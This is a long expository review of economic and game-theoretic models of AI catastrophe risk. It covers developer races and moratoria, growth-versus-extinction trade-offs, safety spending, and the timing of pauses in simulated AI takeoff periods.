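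It can still change the shape of a policy's effect. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for general cooperation games. In these games, an institution rewards each person who cooperates, and welfare is everyone's payoff minus what the institution spends. The table shows one of the paper's examples, in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, and four-fifths of each reward reaches the recipient.

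| Reward per cooperator | Welfare index, weak imitation ($\beta=0.01$) | Welfare index, strong imitation ($\beta=10$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 1.28 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 3.7 |

Every reward lowers welfare when imitation is weak. When imitation is strong, welfare falls, rises and falls again as the reward increases, and the best reward jumps from 0 to about 1.28. The policy conclusion therefore depends on $\beta$, the strength of imitation, even if an analyst chooses its value only for convenience.

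The extra turning points also depend on how Nguyen and colleagues measure welfare. They add it up only over the mixed populations that exist before everyone cooperates or everyone defects. That total is larger when a population takes longer to settle, and populations settle most slowly near a reward of 1.28, where cooperating and defecting have equal payoffs. Averaging welfare over the settled populations instead, using the paper's formula for how often cooperation prevails, produces an inverted U even when imitation is weak. Welfare then peaks at a reward near 1.8 rather than at zero.

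### Choosing a moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a moratorium is each state's best choice if the potential catastrophe is severe enough, but in *The Suicide Region* the threat of such a catastrophe deters nobody from racing.

The moratorium model has two cutoffs much like Fudenberg and Koh's. Each state chooses to pause or race. Pausing makes its AI perfectly safe if it wins, while racing gives its AI a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the harm from a catastrophe is above the lower cutoff, a state does best to pause when its rival pauses. If the harm is above the higher cutoff, it does best to pause even when its rival races. The table gives both cutoffs for two equally capable states, as multiples of the value of a safe win.

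| Share of the prize the loser misses | Uncertainty about who will win | Mutual pause possible above | Mutual race impossible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 100% | Higher | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 70% | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the cutoffs, both states pausing and both states racing are equilibria, and the states' trust in each other decides which one occurs. A capability gap can rule out a mutual pause. At a cost of 2 and with low uncertainty, two equal states may pause or race. If one gains a modest lead, the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. If the lead is twice as large, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard still races because a small chance of overtaking a cautious leader is worth the risk to it.

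### Deploying at an expected loss

In *The Suicide Region*, a player can deploy an AI of value $V$ at a cost of $I$. The AI is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise ruins both players, at a cost of $D$ each. If the player that deploys second receives a share $S$ of the prize, leading and following are worth

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

A player prefers to lead when $L>F$. The ruin term cancels, and the condition becomes

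$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

Suppose the winner takes everything ($S=0$), with $\pi=0.8$, $I=10$ and $D=100$. Players race to deploy once $V$ exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. The range between these values is the suicide region. At $V=30$, a player loses 6 on average by deploying and 20 by letting the rival deploy. If $D$ rises to 1,000, the region runs from 12.5 to 262.5.

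Greater harm from ruin can even speed up the race. If a player believes that its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's, the player also sees leading as a way to protect the world, and this benefit grows with $D$. If the player puts its rival's chance of safety at 75 percent instead of 80, its threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 6.25.

### The assumptions that separate the two models

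A catastrophe harms everyone in both models, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, so shared harm alone doesn't make its severity irrelevant to the decision to race. Severity is irrelevant in *The Suicide Region* because a player that waits is certain to see its rival deploy an equally dangerous system. In the moratorium model, pausing can reduce the risk, because a state that pauses would be safe if it won, and its rival may pause too.

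A small change to the numerical example shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival also holds back if a player waits, and suppose that the players then gain and lose nothing. Waiting is better when

$$q(1-\pi)D>\pi V-I.$$

At $V=30$, this requires $q$ to exceed 70 percent when $D=100$ but only 7 percent when $D=1{,}000$. If there is any chance that restraint is mutual, a larger catastrophe encourages waiting. The cancellation is exact only at $q=0$, so it is not structurally robust.

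*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the May 2026 revision of *The Suicide Region*, defends that assumption by distinguishing two stages. In a 2025 RAND model, states can settle on restraint if the danger is great enough, but they make that choice before the race begins. In the revision, players are already racing and take a rival's acceleration for granted. Which model applies therefore depends partly on what each developer believes, and those beliefs can change.

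The second difference is that, in the moratorium model, somebody still wins the prize after a mutual pause, and wins it safely, so developers give up very little by pausing. If a mutual pause meant that nobody ever built the technology, and a lone racer was sure to win, the lower cutoff in the first row of the table would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. A temporary pause to make AI safe is therefore much easier to sustain through self-interest than a permanent ban.

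The models also favour different policies. *Strategic Preemption* recommends making the player that deploys liable for $2D$, the combined loss of both players. In the example, this raises the deployment cutoff from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which the prize covers everyone's expected losses. Promising the loser 40 percent of the prize has the same effect. No court could collect after an extinction, so the liability has to deter in advance, for instance through collateral.

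In the moratorium model, by contrast, convincing states that a catastrophe would do serious harm may be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites expert warnings, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that a moratorium is becoming more plausible. *The Suicide Region* predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, and that the accident could speed up developers who think they are safer than their rivals. How developers behave after such an accident would be some evidence about which model fits. More direct evidence would come from a case where one developer visibly held back and its rivals had time to respond.

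## Economic growth against catastrophe

A government with no rivals would still have to decide how much danger to accept in return for faster growth. Economists model this choice with a single planner who maximises the welfare of a whole society. Even without rivalry, the planner's decisions can reverse when one assumption about growth, danger or the value of life changes.

### How long to keep using a dangerous technology

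Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate $g$ per year but has a yearly probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. The planner chooses how many years to run it, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta\, v(c)\le g,\qquad v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

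Here $u(c)$ is the utility a person gets from consumption $c$, $u'(c)$ is the extra utility from a little more consumption, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about \$250,000 and puts yearly consumption per person at about \$40,000, so $v$ is about 6 today.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and $v$ rises. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, $\gamma$. With today's consumption set to 1, $v=6+\ln c$ under logarithmic utility ($\gamma=1$) and $v=7c-1$ under more risk-averse utility ($\gamma=2$).

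Suppose $g$ is 10 percent and $\delta$ is 1 percent. The planner stops when $v$ reaches 10. Under logarithmic utility, $\ln c$ must rise to 4, which takes 40 years and makes people 55 times richer. The chance of extinction over that time is $1-e^{-0.4}$, or 33 percent. With $\gamma=2$, the planner stops when $7c-1=10$. This happens after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by only 57 percent and the chance of extinction is 4 percent.

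The rows for 1 and 2 percent below are Jones's, and the others solve the same formula.

| Yearly danger, $\delta$ | Years of use, $\gamma=1$ | Total risk, $\gamma=1$ | Years of use, $\gamma=2$ | Total risk, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Curvature affects how long the planner uses the AI but not whether it starts, since both planners refuse once $\delta$ exceeds $g/6$, or about 1.7 percent. With $\gamma=2$, the total risk the planner accepts rises and then falls as the technology becomes more dangerous, peaking at about 5.4 percent. Safety research that cuts the yearly danger from 2 to 0.5 percent makes extinction more likely, because the planner starts using an AI it would otherwise have refused. Fudenberg and Koh's firms also responded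 to a safer technology by taking more risk, but here the planner counts everyone's losses and still judges the risk worth taking.

Jones describes the two values of $\delta$ as "completely made up". Even if people agreed on a value, those with different incomes would disagree about how much danger to accept. With $\gamma=2$, someone with half the average American consumption would start using the AI if the yearly danger were at most 4 percent, while someone with twice the average would accept at most 0.8 percent.

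### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

| Curvature, $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
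|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When $\gamma$ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption adds little. That limit does not apply to the gain from lower mortality. The planner discounts future utility by 1 percent a year plus the death rate, for a total of 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it. With AI, a constant stream of utility is therefore worth 67 years of utility instead of 50, and this gain by itself justifies a risk of catastrophe of up to 25 percent.

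Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the rate (before mortality) from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which gives future generations much more weight. With infinite consumption and $\gamma=2$, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't reduce mortality, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because future people's longer lives also count for more. The 91 percent figure is this high partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

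### The value of a year of life

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people, takes over society's main decisions and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. With $\gamma=1.5$ and a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would adopt the AI only if people had at least 196 years left.

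These cutoffs depend heavily on how Growiec and Prettner scale utility. They set it to zero at subsistence, and their published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. The third column below gives the resulting value of a year of life. The last column gives the results of solving their model again with Jones's value of 6.

| Curvature, $\gamma$ | Tolerated risk, Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk if that value is 6 |
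|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 47,000 | 8% |

With Jones's value, the planner with $\gamma=1.5$ accepts more than fifty times as much immediate risk, and the 196 years shrink to about 63. Higher curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but the finding that AI must be almost perfectly safe comes mainly from a value of life far above the one American agencies use.

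Growiec and Prettner also explain that a more patient society would accept a higher immediate risk because it cares more about the rapid growth that follows. Their results show this under logarithmic utility, where the tolerated risk rises from 45 to 88 percent as the discount rate falls from 3 to 0.2 percent. With $\gamma=1.5$, the tolerated risk instead falls from 0.28 to 0.08 percent, because the richer future adds little utility while extinction still eliminates all utility.

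### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A planner that can't or won't stop AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the \$10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth \$100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model recommends spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, or 29.5 percent if the planner also cares about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then draws the inputs at random ten million times from these ranges:

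| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 0–100% |
| Part of that share removed by one year's GDP | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | \$5–15 million |
| Time until the danger arrives | 5–20 years |

The average recommended safety spending is 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the draws it is zero. The recommended share rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. It is 7.2, 15.8 and 12.5 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove 20, 50 or 80 percent of the removable risk, respectively. The share is low when spending is ineffective because the money is better used elsewhere, and it falls again at high effectiveness because less money is needed to remove most of the risk.

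However, these shares are too high for the risks Jones assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP. In the baseline, this spending lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about 0.4 years' GDP at \$10 million a life. The mismatch arises because the March 2025 version of the model counts ten years of safety spending but only one year of lost consumption.

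Counting all ten years, the best baseline spending is zero until the extinction risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. It rises to 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so large spending is justified at those probabilities. At a 1 percent risk, the best spending is zero if future people don't count, but about 2.7 percent of GDP if one future generation is included.

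Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption people in a fast-growing AI economy would give up, every year and forever, to remove the risk of extinction. Under logarithmic utility, with a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption growing this fast returns to its original level in about seven years. The figure is less sensitive to the value of life than the cutoffs above, falling only to about 80 percent if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption.

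### When faster growth lowers total risk

In Jones's models, a society that refuses AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that stagnation isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist, and that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper sets out the reasoning. Suppose that the hazard $\delta(A)$ depends only on the level of technology, $A$. Total hazard over all time is then

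$$\int \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. A society that moves through the same technologies twice as fast spends half as long at each level and accumulates half the hazard. If total hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain at either speed, so a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Stopping forever at any level with a positive hazard also makes catastrophe certain.

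Acceleration therefore helps only if the hazard eventually falls fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let society keep a fraction $x$ of the consumption that technology makes possible and give up the rest for safety. The hazard is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},\qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1.$$

A poor society gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises as technology advances. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and their future becomes more valuable, so they give up more consumption to reduce the hazard. The hazard can then follow an inverted U over time, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as countries get richer.

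The fraction kept has to shrink quickly. If it falls in proportion to $A^{-k}$, the hazard declines only when $k$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, this means that each time technology quadruples, the fraction kept must fall by more than half. Solving the equations for the planner's best policy gives, in the long run,

$$k=\frac{\alpha+\gamma-1}{\beta+\gamma-1},$$

which exceeds $\alpha/\beta$ exactly when $\gamma$ is above 1. With logarithmic utility, the planner's safety spending grows too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe.

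The next table uses $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$. It gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever if the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and the planner then follows this long-run policy.

| Curvature, $\gamma$ | Technology grows 2% a year | Technology grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 29% |
| 2 | 22% | 47% |
| 3 | 37% | 61% |

These gains require safety efforts to keep up with wealth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve only with calendar time, so the hazard is $A_t/(1+t)^2$. If technology $A_t$ grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, total hazard is 2 and society has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, catastrophe is certain. Acceleration is therefore dangerous if alignment research and institutions need years that more spending can't shorten, or if governments don't respond to the risk, as could happen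 when developers race.

The second condition concerns how danger divides between state hazard and step hazard. If each advance carries a fixed risk regardless of when it happens, speeding up doesn't change the total step risk, while stopping avoids the risk of later advances. If the yearly step hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of progress, faster growth increases the total step risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate may then be finite, but is still positive if there is any state hazard (December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

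An invented example shows the resulting U-shape. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and the step hazard rises with the square of the growth rate and equals 0.1 percent a year at 2 percent growth. The risk of catastrophe in the time technology takes to double is then 8.3 percent at 1 percent growth, 6.7 percent at 2 percent and 8.3 percent at 4 percent. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches 2 percent, after which any further increase makes them richer but less safe.

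Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also concerns speeding up all technologies together. Faster AI development could bring new dangers sooner without also hastening the defences against them, and the 2024 version acknowledges that advancing protective technologies selectively may do more good than speeding up everything. An earlier draft made risk depend on consumption. According to a summary of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology is the more plausible source of the worst risks. The newer hazard function includes technology directly, but it still relies on the assumption that giving up enough consumption can offset any danger technology creates.

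### Learning by waiting and learning by using

A planner that doesn't know how dangerous AI is may want to find out before adopting it widely. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) favour gradual adoption when information about possible disasters arrives over time and some harm is irreversible. Joshua Gans assumes that society learns about the harms by using AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that faster adoption may then be justified, provided that society can reverse it.

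A two-period example with invented numbers shows how much this assumption matters. An AI has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. In each period of use it yields 1 if it is safe and −2 if it is harmful, so its expected yield is −0.2 per period. The planner can adopt it now or wait, and may find out before the second period whether it is harmful. Each cell compares the expected totals.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
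|---|---|---|
| With time | Wait (0.6 against 0.4) | Wait (0.6 against −0.4) |
| Only through use | Adopt now (0.4 against 0) | Never adopt (0 against −0.4) |

If the planner can learn whether the technology is harmful only by using it, adopting now loses 0.2 on average but reveals whether to continue. The planner can avoid that loss by waiting if the information will arrive anyway. Irreversibility can also justify delaying a technology that is beneficial on average. With a 30 percent chance of harm, an irreversible adoption now yields an expected total of 0.2, while waiting for the information yields 0.7.

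Guerreiro and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where use provides the information. Their model has one developer, which bears only its own share of the external harm from its AI and may be too optimistic about that harm. Their rule has two stages:

1. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it limits the AI to a specified number of test users.
2. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI.

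The number of first-stage users therefore drops abruptly from the whole population to a test sample when expected harm crosses a threshold. A bigger test is more likely to teach us something but exposes society to more harm. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the sample size, the best sample size is proportional to the square of the ratio of expected benefits to harms. A developer whose estimate of that ratio is twice the regulator's would want to test on four times as many people.

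Ordinary taxes don't produce the same result. An optimistic developer expects to pay little under a tax on actual damage, so the tax hardly deters it. A tax on expected damage could correct for the optimism, but the regulator can't observe the developer's beliefs, and the developer would pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. Limiting the number of users avoids this problem. But the model assumes that withdrawing the AI ends the harm, so the rule isn't suited to an AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe during the test.

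### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of these disagreements could narrow with better evidence on how AI affects growth and mortality, how well safety spending works, whether danger comes from the passage of time or from advances, and whether society can undo adoption. Evidence alone can't establish how much weight to give to later years or to people who don't yet exist. In Growiec and Prettner's framework, counting the total welfare of a growing population instead of average welfare amounts to subtracting the population growth rate from the discount rate. With population growth of 1 percent, a 3 percent discount rate becomes 2 percent.

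Curvature depends partly on facts and partly on values. Economists can estimate it from people's choices, and Growiec and Prettner report that most such estimates exceed 1. But these models use a single number for attitudes to ordinary financial risk, to shifting consumption over time and to extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that these attitudes may differ, and that the leaders who decide whether to deploy AI may be much less averse to risk than the public. Jones's planner also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Someone who considers the chance of extinction worse would accept less risk than the planner, even if they agreed with Jones on the facts.

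Even planners who share a commitment to future generations can make opposite choices. In Jones's example with the low discount rate and $\gamma=2$, two planners who agree that the risk of extinction is 50 percent would choose differently if only one of them expected AI to halve mortality.

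## Calibrated simulations of slowing AI development

In Jones's first model, the yearly danger of AI is constant, so waiting cannot make the technology safer. But safety researchers could keep working during a delay, and several simulations compare the benefit of what they would learn with the danger of longer exposure to existing systems. The results depend on how fast researchers learn and how dangerous the delay itself is.

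### What a month of waiting changes

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a takeoff period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed it lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard at any moment is

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

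Capability $F$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\dot F$ is its rate of change. State hazard is $h$ per month, and step hazard is $k$ per unit of capability gained. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and each additional 0.69 units halves both hazards.

During a pause $\dot F$ is zero, so only state hazard remains. Let $m$ be the knowledge a lab gains per month, $A$ the cumulative hazard still ahead, and $w$ the monthly hazard of standing still. If the lab later resumes the path it would have followed anyway, a pause lowers total risk when

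$$mA>w.$$

At the start of the takeoff period, $m=0.086$, $A=1.386$ and $w=0.002$. A month of learning removes 8.3 percent of the hazard ahead, or 0.114, while waiting adds only 0.002. The table gives solutions to Gan's equations for one-month pauses at different dates.

| Start of pause | Later hazard removed | Hazard endured while waiting | Probability of catastrophe (75% with no pause) |
|---|---|---|---|
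| Month 0 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 72.0% |
| Month 12 | 0.101 | 0.017 | 72.8% |
| Month 15 | 0.086 | 0.049 | 74.1% |
| Month 17 | 0.055 | 0.175 | 77.8% |

A late pause holds the lab at an already dangerous capability level, and by then less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Gan finds that pausing stops being worthwhile at month 15.9.

An early pause helps across a wide range of learning rates. A pause at month 0 helps as long as the learning rate $m$ exceeds 0.0017, a fiftieth of the value Gan uses. For a pause at month 17 to help, $m$ would have to exceed 0.28, which is higher than the lab could reach by putting all its compute into safety research.

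### When to launch

Gan credits this condition to Damon Binder, who published a timing model in 2021, and to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Binder's model weighs a one-off risk from launching superintelligence against a background risk of extinction that accumulates until launch. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. If another year's work would raise the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, waiting is better unless the background risk is above 2.5 percent a year.

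Suppose the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches about 1 percent. A government that fears a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch when the launch risk is still about 9 percent.

Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as part of the background risk and considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97 percent. If the technology added only 20 years, that limit would fall to 33 percent.

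When waiting is possible, the best delay is

$$t^*=\frac1r\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the launch risk today, $r$ is the rate at which it falls, and $m_0=1/40$ and $m_1=1/1400$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a launch risk that starts at 80 percent. The risks at launch follow from the formula.

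| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best delay, no discounting | Risk at launch, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 80% | Never launch |
| 0.1% | None | 80% | 612 years |
| 1% | 14.3 years | 69% | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 13.8 years | 19% | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 3% | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1% | 1.9 years |

Without discounting, the best delay first lengthens and then shortens as safety progress gets faster, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow and a short wait is enough when it is fast. By the formula, the delay peaks at about 20 years, when the risk falls by 2.5 percent a year. The non-monotonic result applies only to the length of the delay, since the risk at launch never rises as safety progress gets faster.

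The inverted U disappears in the last column. It appears only if launching at today's risk is better than never launching, since otherwise the best delay with no safety progress is infinite. A 3 percent discount rate gives distant years of life less weight, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 44 percent. An initial risk of 80 percent is then above that limit, so faster safety progress always shortens the delay.

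Discounting the future favours a later launch if superintelligence would only lengthen lives, but an earlier launch if it would also make life much better.

### An early pause or a late one

Bostrom recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once researchers have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Safety should then improve very fast for weeks or months before progress slows. In a model with these phases, the best pause after reaching AGI often lasts between a few months and a few years.

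Gan's scenario favours pausing at the start instead. The two models differ in what they assume about an undeployed system. In Bostrom's model, the main harm from waiting is ordinary mortality, about 0.2 percent a month, and the harm remains low after AGI exists. Gan's early pause has a similar monthly hazard, but by month 17 the state hazard is 18 percent a month. Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous around the arrival of AGI, but in that example mortality only doubles. The value of a late pause therefore depends on whether the lab can contain a finished system while studying it.

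Gan checks whether better learning opportunities would justify waiting. The table gives results for a 12-month pause during which the lab moves the compute it used for capability research to safety.

| Productivity of safety research at the end, relative to the start | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best start | Fall in probability if the pause starts at once | Fall at the best start |
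|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Even a threefold rise in productivity doesn't make waiting worthwhile unless early knowledge also loses much of its value. When both happen, pausing at the best date instead of immediately gains only about three percentage points. In this scenario, whether the pause happens matters much more than exactly when it starts, provided it doesn't start in the last few months.

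Developers may also do better to base the launch date on test results than to fix it in advance. Bostrom adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system repeatedly passes and to keep working on it if it repeatedly fails.

### Slowing down without learning anything

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development only changes how long people spend at each capability level. Gan proves that, in that case, permanently limiting the share of compute for capability research raises total risk. In the scenario, such a limit delays the end of the takeoff period by a year and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring labs to do their research with older models adds 16.8 percentage points, because it slows them most near the end of the period, when state hazard is highest.

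The same limit on research, combined with a minimum share for safety, lowers the probability by 15 to 71 percentage points in ten versions of the model in which safety research works. The productivity of safety research therefore determines whether the policy raises or lowers the probability.

A pause at the start is an exception. Gan finds that a 12-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even with no learning. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at each dangerous capability level. Bostrom lists the same build-up of unused compute among the ways a pause could backfire, because it could cause explosive progress once the pause ends.

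The disagreement arises from how step hazard depends on speed, which also mattered in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If it instead rises with the square of speed, and full-speed development is as dangerous as before, solving the same example shows that the pause *raises* the probability by 2.7 points. The benefit of an early pause without learning is therefore not structurally robust.

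Bostrom also lists dangers that neither model covers. Development could move to less careful countries or into military programmes, and pausing too early could make people less willing to pause again when it would help more.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline together

A regulator may want to limit both the monthly hazard and the delay, since a long delay could let a rival country take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings*, Gan asks how productive safety research must be to meet both limits. Gan caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for the industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and requires every capability milestone to arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

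Without safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. The lab therefore needs $\ln 57$, or about 4.05, units of safety knowledge. If it puts all its compute into safety research, it gains 0.236 units a month and needs 17.2 months. It has 30 months, since development takes 18 months at full speed and the permitted delay adds 12. If safety research is less than $17.2/30=0.57$ times as productive as in the scenario, no policy can stay within both the hazard ceiling and the permitted delay.

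This bound leaves the lab no compute for building the system. Gan therefore also works out a plan that does:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research.
2. It then follows the original development path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it can match the original pace with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The rest goes to safety.

This plan needs 4.74 units of knowledge, because step hazard doubles the danger of the final advance, and it produces about 6.84 at the scenario's productivity. It therefore works if productivity is at least $4.74/6.84=0.69$ times the scenario's value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times that value, Gan neither finds a policy that keeps both promises nor rules one out.

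Better evidence about productivity would reduce the loss that the promises impose on customers. At 0.69, customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of their value over five years, and the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. A regulator that could rule out values below the scenario's could shorten the initial phase to 7.5 months and reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent at the same risk.

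A ceiling on monthly hazard can raise the total probability of catastrophe if there is no deadline. Gan simulates a lab that slows down just enough to stay below the ceiling. If safety research is half as productive as in the scenario, the lab finishes 25 months late and the total probability rises by 6.6 percentage points, because the rule caps the hazard in each month but not the number of months. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly.

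The two bounds change little if the takeoff period lasts 36 months, falling to 0.50 and 0.59. They don't change if full-speed development is less dangerous, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the same formulas would give about 0.35 and 0.46. The plan is more sensitive to old knowledge becoming obsolete. If half of it stops working as systems advance, the plan needs higher productivity than the scenario's.

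### Three racing labs and a common rule

*Risk Ceilings* assumes that the lab obeys. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, Gan uses the same takeoff model to ask how fast labs would choose to go. Each of three labs picks a fixed share of compute for capability research, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, the labs can't respond to each other along the way. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

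Under a common rule, the labs choose a single research share that maximises their joint payoff. One more month of delay reduces that payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting, so they accept it if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, for two reasons. It counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality, and this triples the required reduction to 0.0075. A lab that delays alone also becomes less likely to win the prize, which adds another 0.075.

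| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

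In all these cases, each lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety. Raising that share to 25 percent lowers the risk under the common rule from 5.8 to 4.1 percent. Under the same requirement, racing labs raise their research share to 75 percent, and their risk is still 53.6 percent.

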